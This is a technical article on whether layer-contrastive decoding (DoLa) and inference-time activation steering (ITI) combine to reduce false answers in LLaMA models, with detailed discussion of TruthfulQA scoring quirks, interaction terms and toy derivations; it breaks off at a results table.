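# Combining layer-contrastive decoding with activation steering for truthfulness

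## The two kinds of method and how their effects are scored

Layer-contrastive decoding and activation steering are two families of techniques that aim to make a language model give fewer false answers by intervening as it generates text, without retraining it. Layer-contrastive decoding changes how the next word is chosen. It compares the final layer's prediction with predictions read from earlier layers and favours words whose probability rose along the way. Activation steering changes the internal numbers from which the model computes its prediction, usually by adding a vector to them. Because the two methods act at different places, it is technically possible to use them together.

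The standard example of layer-contrastive decoding is Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa), which subtracts one early layer's prediction from the final layer's. The standard example of activation steering is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which shifts the activations of a few dozen of the network's components in a direction associated with true statements. Both date from 2023. Related methods followed in 2024. SLED uses all the early layers to adjust the final scores, TruthX edits activations in a learned latent space, and Activation Decoding uses activations to rescore words without changing the activations themselves. Most experiments that combine such methods used the first two generations of LLaMA, Meta's openly released models, which newer models have long since surpassed.

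Whether the gains from the two methods add together depends partly on how the methods work and partly on how their effects are scored. Some of the scores have quirks large enough to create or hide an effect.

### From activations to a word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, based on the text so far. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding adds the most probable token to the text, then repeats the process.

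The model computes its logits from the output of the last layer in a stack. LLaMA-7B, the seven-billion-parameter model used in much of this literature, has 32 layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position. Attention is divided into separate heads, 32 per layer in LLaMA-7B and 1,024 in total, and each head adds its own contribution to the residual stream. The intermediate values in these computations are called activations.

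After the last layer, a linear map called the vocabulary head converts the stream into logits. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the vector changes gradually, so applying the same map after an earlier layer, such as layer 16, usually gives a usable but cruder prediction. DoLa depends on this technique, which is called early exit.

### DoLa

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the capital of Washington State as an example. The probability of "Seattle" stays similar throughout the network, presumably because the word fits the sentence well, while the probability of "Olympia", the right answer, rises in the upper layers. If early layers already capture which words are plausible and later layers add factual knowledge, then subtracting an early prediction from the final one should favor factual answers over merely plausible ones.

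For every new token, DoLa computes a probability distribution from the final layer and from each of a set of candidate early layers. In LLaMA-7B, the candidates are the even-numbered layers in either the lower half (0 to 15, where 0 is the embedding) or the upper half (16 to 31). Chuang and colleagues chose between the halves using validation data. The upper half always worked better for TruthfulQA, the benchmark of short questions described below, while the lower half worked better for the long paragraphs of the FACTOR benchmark and the arithmetic problems of GSM8K.

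DoLa then selects the premature layer, the one it will subtract. It measures how far each candidate's distribution lies from the final one by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions p and q with midpoint m = (p + q)/2, this is the average of two Kullback-Leibler divergences:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The divergence between a candidate layer and the final layer is zero when the two agree and largest when they put their probability on different tokens. The method picks the candidate with the largest divergence, so the choice can change at every token. Chuang and colleagues tested this rule on 3,250 examples of news text with the names marked. For ordinary tokens, the layer most different from the final one was the embedding layer about 76% of the time. For tokens in names of people, places and organisations, that share fell to 36%, and more than half the time the most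 different layer was in the upper part of the stack. LLaMA-7B seems to settle its predictions of function words in early layers and keep changing its predictions of names almost until the final layer. Picking the layer at random worked badly on FACTOR for the three larger LLaMA models (on news text the 13B model fell from 61.1 to 53.8), though the 7B model still gained slightly.

With the premature layer M in hand, each token x gets a new score, the log of the ratio between its final probability and its early one:

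score(x) = log q_final(x) − log q_M(x)

Ratios can be misleading when both probabilities are tiny. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has become a hundred times more likely but is still implausible. DoLa therefore applies a plausibility filter that keeps only tokens whose final-layer probability is at least 0.1 times that of the top token. A softmax over the remaining tokens' scores gives the new distribution.

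In an invented example, the final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.45, "Olympia" 0.40 and "Spokane" 0.02, while the early layer gives them 0.50, 0.05 and 0.0001. Spokane has the largest ratio, 200, but the filter removes it because its final-layer probability of 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.045. Olympia's ratio is 8 and Seattle's is 0.9. If no other tokens pass the filter, Olympia ends up with a probability of about 0.90, although greedy decoding would have chosen "Seattle". Among the tokens that pass the filter, the final layer's probabilities affect the new ranking only through the ratio.

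DoLa's outputs tended to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so Chuang and colleagues added a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. On two reasoning benchmarks, the penalty helped DoLa but hurt the unmodified model. An experiment that applies the penalty to only one of them changes two things at once, so anyone comparing them has to decide whether the penalty is part of the method. DoLa needs labelled data only to choose the layer range, and it slows decoding by 1 to 8%.

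### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) starts from the finding that LLaMA-7B contains information about truth that doesn't reach its output. On TruthfulQA, a simple classifier reading the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model produced true answers.

Li and colleagues paired each TruthfulQA question with its true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs. They ran each pair through the model and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. Each probe was a linear classifier of the form sigmoid(θ · x), where x is the head's output and θ is a vector of learned weights. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best,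 for head 18 in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. ITI ranks the heads by probe accuracy and intervenes only on the top K, where K is usually 48 for LLaMA-7B.

Each selected head needs a direction in which to shift its activations. The "mass mean shift", which is the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones, worked better than the probe's own weight vector. On the benchmark's combined score for true and informative answers, the unmodified model reached 30.5, the probe direction 34.8 and the mass mean shift 42.3. The probe direction separates true from false best, so the best direction for detecting truth is not necessarily the best one for steering the model towards true answers. Random directions gave 31.2, so the effect does not come from disturbing the activations as such.

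At generation time ITI changes the output of each selected head as follows, where θ is now the mass-mean direction scaled to length one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength:

x → x + α σ θ

The method adds the vector again at every new token. With α = 15, the shift is fifteen standard deviations. This is large, but one head among 1,024 has little influence, and the network still works after large changes to it. Because the added vector never varies, an engineer can fold it permanently into the model's bias terms, which slows the model very little.

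As the steering strength α rises, the model makes fewer false statements but replies "I have no comment" more often, so the combined score rises to a peak and then falls. Steering all attention heads gave a best result of 35.4, against 42.3 when only selected heads were steered. Li and colleagues found no theoretical argument for a particular strength and left users to choose it according to how much unhelpfulness they will accept for fewer falsehoods.

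This curve matters for any combination because researchers usually tune α for ITI running alone. If a second method also makes the model more cautious, that α may be too high for the two together, and a disappointing joint result would then reflect the tuning as much as the pairing. Li and colleagues describe ITI as orthogonal to the choice of decoding algorithm. This is true of the implementation, since any decoder can run on a steered model, but the effects of the two methods may still depend on each other.

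### TruthfulQA: multiple choice

Nearly all the evidence comes from one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror or whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 437 of these by trying questions on GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. They used that experience to write the other 380, which they did not test. The questions target what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely because people often write them. Every question comes with sets of true and false reference answers. Two outside readers who checked the material disagreed with the reference answers on 6 to 7% of the questions they saw.

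In the multiple-choice version the model chooses nothing in the ordinary sense. A program appends each reference answer to the question and reads off how probable the model finds it. Three scores come out of these numbers, and *CHAIR* (2025) gives the clearest definitions of them:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer scores above every false one.
- MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to true answers, after scaling the probabilities of all the reference answers to sum to one.
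- MC3 is the share of true answers that score above every false answer, averaged over questions.

MC1 and MC2 can part company. Take one question with two true answers and two false ones, and two imaginary methods:

| | Best true | Other true | False 1 | False 2 | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Method A | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
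| Method B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |

Method A scores the full point on MC1 because the best answer ranks first by a narrow margin, even though the true answers lose probability overall. Method B shifts a lot of probability to the true answers but scores zero on MC1 because one false answer still ranks first.

MC1 and MC2 can also move in opposite directions on real data. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a notebook for the company's steering toolkit, reimplements the method on LLaMA-7B and breaks the scores down by category. Overall, MC1 rose from 27.5 to 34.0 and MC2 from 41.7 to 44.7. In the Misinformation category, MC1 fell from 75.0 to 58.3 while MC2 rose from 35.7 to 47.9. On questions about location, MC1 rose by 9 points while MC2 fell by 10. The absolute gains are not very reliable because 797 of the 817 questions scored had also supplied the training data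 for the probes, but the divergence between the scores does not depend on this overlap.

Papers also compute these scores differently under the same names. *TruthFlow* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, following what it calls standard practice, whereas the IBM code divides that sum by the number of tokens. This difference can reverse a ranking. A four-token answer with probability 0.5 per token has a summed score of −2.77, which is higher than the −3.57 of a ten-token answer with probability 0.7 per token. After dividing by length, the longer answer scores higher, at −0.36 against −0.69. *Quantized but Deceptive* (2025) describes MC2 as the proportion of questions on which the true answers together outweigh the false ones. That is a yes-or-no count, whereas other papers average probabilities. Its MC3 requires *all* the true answers to score higher than the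 false ones.

MC2 has a further weakness, and it bears directly on DoLa. The score depends on how widely the numbers are spread as well as on their order. To compute it for its own method, *CHAIR* multiplies its scores by 300 before turning them into probabilities, and notes that this leaves MC1 and MC3 untouched. Chuang and colleagues made a choice of the same kind. They found that leaving out the final softmax, so that an answer's score is a sum of raw log-ratios, improved DoLa's results on TruthfulQA multiple choice, and they adopted this for that one test. On LLaMA-7B:

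| | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with the softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
| DoLa without it | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |

Half of the 23-point gain in MC2 comes from that decision, which barely changes MC1. Both versions of the score appear in the literature. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) reports an MC2 of 52.21 for DoLa on the same model. A study that takes DoLa's score from one source and the combined method's score from another could therefore report an interaction of more than ten points that is due entirely to the missing softmax.

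MC1, MC2 and MC3 all belong to TruthfulQA's older multiple-choice design. The Alignment Forum post *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's creators, recommends a version with two options per question, partly because a model can sometimes pick out the true answer in a longer list as the odd one out.

### TruthfulQA: written answers

Lin and colleagues meant the main test to be written answers, which the model gives in its own words and a judge marks for truth and informativeness. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that only ever said "No comment" would score 100% for truth. To guard against this, an answer counts as informative only if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The best model of 2021 answered 58% of the questions truthfully and 21% both truthfully and informatively, compared with 94% and 87% for the human participant.

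Human marking is expensive, so Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on human verdicts. This "GPT-judge" matched human raters on 90 to 96% of held-out answers, and the early DoLa and ITI papers relied on judges of this type. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) scores answers by their similarity to the references and warns that its results are not comparable with the verdicts of fine-tuned judges. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) found that the apparent effect of one decoding method ranged from +1 to −21 points depending on the judge and judge prompt.

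Many papers also report the rejection rate, the share of answers that read "I have no comment". The usual prompt tells the model to give this answer unless it is completely certain. The truth score can be very misleading without the rejection rate. In Chuang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-33B, DoLa lowered the truth score from 62.5% to 56.4%, but it also lowered the rejection rate from 38.1% to 8.2% and raised informativeness from 69.0% to 92.4%.

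Truth*Info is meant to settle such cases with one number, but the term has two meanings. Li and colleagues define it as the average truth score multiplied by the average informativeness score. It can also mean the share of individual answers that are both true and informative, which is what we want to know. The two can differ widely. In a test of an unmodified Llama-3 model, Sun found that 66% of answers were true, 69% were informative and 59% were both, whereas multiplying the first two figures gives about 46%.

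Chuang and colleagues' main table appears to mix the two ways of calculating Truth*Info. Unmodified LLaMA-33B scores 62.5% for truth and 69.0% for informativeness. The product is 43.1%, but the table gives 31.7%, which is almost the smallest overlap those two percentages allow. Uninformative answers are nearly always true, so the share of answers that are both true and informative should be close to that minimum. The entry for contrastive decoding, an older method that subtracts a smaller model's predictions, is 36.7%, the product of its two scores, 81.5% and 45.0%. By the table's figures, contrastive decoding improves the 33B model by 5 points. If we also use products for the other entries, it makes the model 6 points worse, and DoLa's gain shrinks from 17.4 points to 9.0. For LLaMA-7B, DoLa's gain shrinks less, from 13.9 points to 12.1. Truth*Info figures from different papers therefore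 can't be compared until someone recalculates them as products.

### Open-domain questions

Open-domain question answering tests ordinary factual recall without giving the model a passage to read. The usual datasets are Natural Questions, drawn from real Google searches; TriviaQA, written by trivia enthusiasts; and HotpotQA, whose questions need two or more facts. A program compares the model's short answers with accepted answers after converting both to lowercase and removing punctuation and articles.

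Exact match gives 1 if the two strings are then identical and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "Wole Soyinka" and the model writes "the writer Wole Soyinka". Exact match is 0, while precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, giving an F1 of 0.8. If a question has several accepted answers, the model's answer is scored against the one it matches best. Both scores therefore depend on wording as well as knowledge, and a method that makes answers longer can lower them even when the facts are correct.

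These scores give no credit for "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as true. The same shift toward caution can therefore appear as a gain on one benchmark and a loss on the other.

Some results on these datasets use measures other than exact match or F1. Li and colleagues tested ITI on Natural Questions and TriviaQA by having GPT-4 write a plausible false answer to each question and checking whether LLaMA-7B assigned the true answer a higher probability. ITI raised accuracy from 46.6 to 51.3 on Natural Questions and from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA. Telling a right answer from a single false one is much easier than producing the right answer, and these gains cannot be converted into points of exact match.

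### When two gains add

To find out whether two methods add up, an experimenter needs four scores from the same model, prompt and judge: with neither method, with each alone, and with both. The interaction term is

I = S(both) − S(A) − S(B) + S(neither)

which is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains. Suppose method A alone adds 6 points and method B alone adds 4. If the pair adds more than 10, the result is more than additive. If it adds 10, the gains are additive and I is zero. Anything from 6 up to 10 is overlap: the pair gives less than the sum, but no less than the better method alone. Below 6 there is interference, and the user would do better to switch B off. The labels assume that each method helps on its own. Where one of them does harm, a pair can have an interaction term of zero and still fall short of the better method, and both facts then need stating.

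Li and colleagues tested all four conditions, though they combined ITI with few-shot prompting (showing the model worked examples before the question). On Truth*Info, LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 with neither method, 49.5 with prompting, 43.5 with ITI and 51.4 with both. The separate gains are 19.0 and 13.0, the joint gain is 20.9, and I = −11.1. The two methods overlap heavily, since ITI adds 13.0 points to the plain model and only 1.9 to the prompted one. On multiple-choice accuracy, the same four conditions score 25.7, 32.5, 25.9 and 32.5, and the interaction is −0.2. This near-zero interaction is not evidence that the methods combine well, because ITI alone raised the score by only 0.2 points, leaving almost no gain for overlap to reduce.

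The term can be negative even when two methods don't interfere with each other, because fewer errors remain to correct as the score rises. In that experiment, prompting removed about 27% of the unmodified model's failures and ITI about 19%. If each had removed its percentage independently of the other, the pair would have scored 59.0, whereas simple addition predicts 62.5. So roughly 3.5 points of the 11.1-point shortfall would have appeared even if the methods were independent. The remaining 7.6 points need another explanation, such as both methods correcting the same questions.

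The choice of score can also make the methods appear to interact. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, the true answer starts with 40% of the probability, and each method raises that by 6 percentage points. Together they raise it to 52%. MC2 measures the probability of the true answer, so the gains add. MC1 measures only whether the true answer is more probable than the false one, which here requires more than 50%. Either method alone reaches 46% and leaves MC1 unchanged, but the two together pass 50%, so their combined effect on MC1 looks more than additive.

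The four scores must also share a baseline. Chuang and colleagues report a Truth*Info score of 26.9 for unmodified LLaMA-7B, while Li and colleagues report 30.5. ITI's score of 43.5 is therefore a gain of either 16.6 or 13.0 points, so the choice of baseline alone changes the measured effect of a single method by 3.6 points. Sampling noise adds further uncertainty. Sun calculated that a comparison of two methods on TruthfulQA can reliably detect differences of at least about 4.8 points. An interaction term will usually need a larger effect to be detected because it depends on four scores.

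## What happens when a steered model is decoded by layer contrast

DoLa scores a token by the difference between the final layer's prediction and an earlier one, taken at the premature layer in the same forward pass. If ITI changes only the final prediction, the difference contains the whole change, but part of it cancels if the early prediction changes too. The effect of steering on the score therefore depends on where the steering vector enters relative to the premature layer. The argument below is derived from the two algorithms and is not a published finding. It starts from a linear approximation that holds only roughly for real networks.

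### How the subtraction treats a steering vector

Suppose steering adds a vector v to the residual stream at layer L. The vocabulary head holds a vector of weights w for every token, and a token's logit is the dot product of w with the stream. Take a true token T and a false token F that compete for the next position. T's margin over F at any layer is the difference between their logits there. It equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, since the softmax divides both by the same total. Call the margin m_N at the final layer and m_M at the premature layer. As long as both tokens pass the plausibility filter, DoLa prefers T to F when

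D = m_N − m_M

is positive.

In the crudest approximation, steering doesn't change the updates that the layers above L compute. The vector then stays unchanged in the stream and adds s = (w_T − w_F) · v to the margin at every layer from L upwards. If the premature layer is below L, m_N rises by s and m_M doesn't change, so D rises by s, as much as ordinary decoding would gain from steering. If the premature layer is at or above L, both margins rise by s and D doesn't change, so steering would not affect the ranking of the tokens that pass the filter.

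In a real model, the vector changes what later layers compute, so the two margins rarely move by the same amount. If steering changes the final margin by δ_N and the premature margin by δ_M, D changes by δ_N − δ_M. For example, if steering raises the premature margin by 0.5 and the remaining layers increase that gain to 2, D rises by 1.5. If steering raises the premature margin by 2 and the remaining layers reduce that gain to 0.5, D falls by 1.5, and the contrast penalises T because of a shift that favoured it.

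ITI takes its directions from the outputs of attention heads, and these directions may not produce a preference for particular words when the vocabulary head is applied to them. Later layers may first have to convert a general shift towards truth into a higher score for "Olympia". If most of that conversion happens above the premature layer, δ_M is small and the contrast keeps nearly all of the steering effect, even though the vector was added below that layer. Li and colleagues make no claim about what ITI does to the model's internal representations, so where the conversion happens is an open question. It would be easy to test by running the steered and unsteered models on the same text, measuring δ_M and δ_N at the two exits, and computing 1 − δ_M/δ_N, the fraction of the steering effect that the contrast keeps.

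Normalisation makes cancellation worse. LLaMA rescales the stream to a standard length before applying the vocabulary head, so a vector's influence on the logits depends on its size relative to the stream. This example assumes that the program applies the same rescaling at the early exit. The stream usually grows as layers add to it. If it is half as long at the premature layer as at the final one, a vector that stays unchanged between them and adds 1 to the final margin adds 2 to the premature margin, so D falls by 1. Normalisation alone can therefore turn cancellation into reversal, unless the later layers amplify the vector enough to compensate.

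The argument so far compares tokens at a single position, but multiple-choice scoring compares whole answers, where the softmax totals also matter. Chuang and colleagues dropped the final softmax for TruthfulQA, so each token's score kept the difference between the two layers' log totals. Steering changes these totals by different amounts, so it can alter an answer's score even where its effect on the margins between tokens cancels completely.

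### ITI's heads and DoLa's layers

ITI adds several constant vectors, one for each layer that contains selected heads. Each vector enters the residual stream between that layer's attention and its feed-forward network. In the crude approximation, the contrast keeps only the vectors that enter above the premature layer.

For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues found that the network processes information about truth mostly in early to middle layers. IBM lists the ten heads with the most accurate probes from its own run: three in layer 11, two in layer 12, and one each in layers 13, 15, 16, 17 and 18. For TruthfulQA, DoLa chooses its premature layer from the even-numbered layers between 16 and 30. The two numberings differ by one, because IBM calls the first transformer layer 0 while DoLa gives that number to the embedding. After correcting for this, the ten heads fall as follows:

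| Premature layer (DoLa's numbering) | Heads acting at or below it | Heads acting above it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 18 | 9 | 1 |
| 20 to 30 | 10 | 0 |

These ten are only part of the usual 48 heads, and some of the others may be in higher layers. But nearly all of the best-supported heads act before the early layer that DoLa contrasts with the final one.

The applicable row of the table depends on the token. In Chuang and colleagues' news-text test, layers 16 and 18 were never the furthest from the final layer when the next token belonged to a name. A layer from 22 to 30 was the furthest for 58% of such tokens, including 25% for which it was layer 30. For most of the other name tokens, the embedding was the furthest. DoLa excludes the embedding on TruthfulQA, so it would use some other layer from the upper half for those tokens, but the test doesn't show which.

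A variant of DoLa that subtracts the same layer at every token gives more direct evidence. Chuang and colleagues tried every layer on validation data, and for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, layer 30 did best on both halves of the data. Subtracting it scored 34.5 on MC1, 68.3 on MC2 and 40.0 on MC3, compared with 32.2, 63.8 and 32.1 for standard DoLa. DoLa without steering therefore does best on this benchmark when it subtracts a layer only two from the end, by which point all ten steered heads have acted. Any steering effect that survives the subtraction must come from how the last two layers process the shift.

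Using the embedding as the only premature layer avoids the cancellation, because ITI doesn't change the embedding. With this setting, unsteered LLaMA-7B scored 31.6, 61.7 and 30.1, at most about two points below standard DoLa on each measure. That drop might be reasonable to accept when combining the methods. Cancellation should also be rarer on FACTOR and GSM8K, where DoLa draws its candidate layers from the lower half of the network and most of ITI's strongest heads are near the top of that half or above it.

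### Steering can change which layer DoLa subtracts

DoLa picks the candidate layer whose next-token prediction is furthest from the final layer's, and steering changes these distances. The effect could be widespread, since steering also shifts predictions on ordinary web text. On such text, Li and colleagues measured a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.40 between steered and unsteered next-token predictions at their usual settings, compared with 0.02 for steering in a random direction.

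In an invented example with only two possible tokens, the unsteered model gives token T a probability of 0.3 at the final layer, 0.2 at layer 16 and 0.1 at layer 24. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final layer is 0.007 for layer 16 and 0.032 for layer 24, so DoLa subtracts layer 24's log-probabilities. If a steering vector is added after layer 16, it might raise T to 0.6 at the final layer and 0.4 at layer 24 while layer 16 stays at 0.2. The divergence is then 0.086 for layer 16 and 0.020 for layer 24, so DoLa switches to layer 16. This gives T a lead of 1.79 over the other token in the contrasted scores, compared with 0.81 if DoLa had kept layer 24.

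This switch works against cancellation. Steering moves the final prediction away from layers that don't carry the vector, while layers that do carry it move along with the final one, so the selection rule tends to pick an unsteered layer as the reference. It can favour a steered layer instead if steering brings the final prediction closer to what the lower layers already favoured. On LLaMA-7B the rule has little chance to pick an unsteered layer, because even layer 16 already carries seven of the ten strongest heads.

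### What the plausibility filter adds

DoLa's filter uses only the final layer's probabilities, so the subtraction between layers can't cancel steering's effect on which tokens pass. Steering can raise a true token above the filter's threshold, which is a tenth of the top token's probability, without making it the most probable token. DoLa can then promote it.

| First toy case | T | F | Result |
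|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered final layer | 0.06 | 0.90 | F wins; the filter bars T |
| Steered final layer | 0.25 | 0.70 | F wins; T passes the filter |
| Premature layer, unshifted | 0.05 | 0.80 | |
| Log-ratio, steered final to premature | 1.61 | −0.13 | T wins |

Neither method corrects this error alone. On the unsteered model the threshold is 0.09, so DoLa discards T, even though T's log-ratio of 0.18 is slightly higher than F's 0.12. Steering alone leaves F well ahead. Together they produce the right word, so the interaction term on this question is +1.

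The correction would narrowly hold even if the premature layer contained the whole steering shift and the contrast cancelled it completely. T's margin in the contrast would drop from 1.74 to its unsteered value of 0.06, which is still positive, and T now passes the filter.

| Second toy case | T | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered final layer | 0.50 | 0.42 | T wins |
| Premature layer, shifted | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
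| Log-ratio, steered final to premature | −0.18 | 0.34 | F wins |

In this example, steering alone gives the right word, but adding the contrast changes the output to the wrong one. T leads at both layers, but its lead is smaller at the later layer, and DoLa favours the word that gains relative to the other between layers, which is F. DoLa assumes that later layers add facts to an early guess. Here steering has already made the true word the early guess, and the later layers shift probability back towards the familiar falsehood. F easily passes the filter, so it stays a candidate. If F is also chosen without steering, with or without DoLa, the interaction on this question is −1.

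A benchmark may contain both kinds of error, which offset each other in the average. An interaction term near zero could mean that the methods don't affect each other, or that their interaction corrects as many answers as it spoils. Only results for individual questions can distinguish these cases.

The filter can matter even more in multiple-choice scoring. A barred token would ordinarily score minus infinity, which would rule out the whole answer, so Chuang and colleagues used −1,000 instead. This penalty is still far larger than the differences that normally separate short answers. A single barred token in a true answer can therefore rank it below every false answer without one, and steering that lifts the token just over the threshold removes the whole penalty. Steering can also do harm by making one token very probable, which raises the threshold for all the others and may bar a true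 token that DoLa would otherwise have promoted.

### Contrasting two steered copies

Cancellation happens because DoLa takes both predictions from one steered pass. An alternative is to run the model twice, steer the two runs in opposite directions, and contrast their final layers. *Activation Steering Decoding* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images and often describe objects that aren't there.

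To find their steering vector, they had each model describe 1,000 photographs from a collection whose objects human annotators had already labelled. A program split each description into sentences and marked every token in a sentence as hallucinated if the sentence mentioned an object missing from the labels. At each layer, the steering vector runs from the average activation on hallucinated tokens to the average on the others. One copy of the model adds this vector with strength λ₊ and the other subtracts it with strength λ₋. The two sets of logits then combine as

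logit = (1 + α) · logit₊ − α · logit₋

where α is the weight of the contrast (unrelated to ITI's α). The linear approximation shows why nothing cancels. If one unit of steering shifts the logits by d, the copies produce z + λ₊d and z − λ₋d, and the formula gives

z + [(1 + α)λ₊ + αλ₋] d

The unsteered logits z keep a weight of 1, and the two shifts add together. In a strictly linear network, with α = 1 and the best strengths that Su and colleagues found (0.2 for the positive copy and 0.4 for the negative one), the result would be the same as ordinary steering at strength 0.8, so the second copy would be pointless. Its advantage must therefore come from the nonlinearity of real networks. Su and colleagues argue that small shifts leave the rest of the information in the activations intact, while the contrast enlarges their effect on the output.

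Their comparison with plain steering supports this. LLaVA-1.5-7B (a model built on the LLaMA family) correctly answered 85.1% of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. Plain steering added at most 1.8 points, at strength 0.3, and at strength 0.5 it lowered accuracy on two other sets of images by about 3 and 3.5 points. The two-copy method reached 88.0% on the first set and raised accuracy on the other two from 79.0% to 85.1% and from 76.6% to 83.5%. The 88.0% may be slightly inflated because it is the best score in the grid of strengths that Su and colleagues tried on the same questions. In a captioning test on 500 images, the share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 51% to 40%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

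Running both copies as one batch added 12 to 19% to generation time. The vector comes from labels for 80 kinds of object, and Su and colleagues say the method mainly addresses invented objects, not wrong colours or spatial relations. The results show that contrast and steering can work together when both copies use the same vector, but they don't yield an interaction term, because there is no "contrast alone" condition to measure. With the steering strength at zero, the two copies are identical and the formula returns the plain model.

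DoLa could also use a second pass, taking the final prediction from a steered run and the premature prediction from an unsteered one, as in the first toy case. The steering vector would then not affect the premature prediction, whichever layer DoLa chose. The unsteered run could stop at the premature layer, but that would still mean computing half the network again for layer 16 and nearly all of it for layer 30.

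### A tested combination in IBM's toolkit

Software for such experiments already exists. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes AISteer360, an IBM library that sorts steering methods by where they act. State controls change activations or attention during the forward pass, and output controls change the decoding. ITI is a state control, and DoLa fits the definition of an output control. The library can chain several controls in one pipeline, but its ITI notebook runs ITI without an output control.

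IBM's notebook *Composite Steering for Truthfulness* tests a state control, PASTA, with an output control, DeAL, on TruthfulQA using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. PASTA multiplies the attention from selected heads, six in this notebook, to chosen words in the prompt, here an instruction to answer truthfully and avoid common misconceptions. DeAL extends several candidate answers by a fixed number of tokens, scores them with a reward function, keeps the best and repeats. The experiment uses neither a steering vector nor a contrast between layers, but it includes all four conditions (neither method, each alone, and both together), so readers can calculate the interaction between the two methods.

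IBM used 147 questions from three TruthfulQA categories, sampled five answers per question for each setting, and had a larger Qwen model judge them. The percentages of answers judged true were:

| PASTA strength | No DeAL | DeAL, 15 tokens ahead | 20 ahead | 25 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PASTA | 27.9 | 48.3 | 42.3 | 40.3 |
| 1 | 24.8 | 45.7 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| 5 | 29.1 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 44.4 |
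| 20 | 27.3 | 49.1 | 49.5 | 46.5 |

The best pair is PASTA at 20 with DeAL looking 20 tokens ahead. PASTA alone lowers truthfulness by 0.6 points and DeAL alone raises it by 14.4, but together they raise it by 21.6. That is an interaction of +7.8 points, the amount by which the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones. Informativeness falls from 86.9% with neither method to 65.6% with both, and DeAL accounts for nearly all of the drop. Truth multiplied by informativeness is 24.2 with neither method, 24.5 with PASTA, 27.5 with DeAL and 32.5 with both, an interaction of +4.7. Eight of the nine pairs in the table have a positive interaction on truthfulness.

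Multiplying attention by 1 should leave the model unchanged, so the row for strength 1 should match the one above it. It differs by up to 3.1 points, and its interactions, which should be zero, are +0.5, +3.5 and +3.9. Noise of that size could account for about half of the best result. The pattern at strength 20 (+1.4, +7.8 and +6.8) still suggests that the combined effect of the two methods is larger than the sum of their separate effects, but it doesn't establish this.

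DeAL's reward is a more serious problem. It measures how closely a candidate matches TruthfulQA's true answers compared with its false ones, so the decoder relies on reference answers that a user with a new question would not have. The judge also makes clear mistakes. When asked when the Declaration of Independence was signed, the pair gave the correct date, 2 August 1776, and the judge marked the answer true but uninformative. The unsteered model gave the same date and added that the formal adoption was on 4 July, but the judge marked that answer false.

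Miehling and colleagues hypothesize that PASTA gives DeAL's search better and more varied candidates, though they say that the contribution of each method in such combinations is generally not well understood. Their hypothesis resembles the first toy case, where steering makes the true token available to the decoder, which then picks it. DeAL never subtracts an earlier layer's prediction, so the cancellation that the derivation predicts for ITI and DoLa cannot occur with this pair.

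## DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention measured separately on the same models

Two papers, from 2023 and 2024, report results for both DoLa and ITI on the same models. One uses the original LLaMA-7B, and the other uses three LLaMA-2 chat models. When Sun tested both methods on the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 2026, neither beat greedy decoding. The older results still matter here because they show what each method does alone, including that the two have opposite effects on how often a chat model declines to answer.

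### LLaMA-7B

Chuang and colleagues give these percentages for TruthfulQA:

| | Truth | Informativeness | Truth*Info | Rejections | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 30.4 | 96.3 | 26.9 | 2.9 | 25.6 |
| ITI | 49.1 | – | 43.5 | – | 25.9 |
| DoLa | 42.1 | 98.3 | 40.8 | 0.6 | 32.2 |

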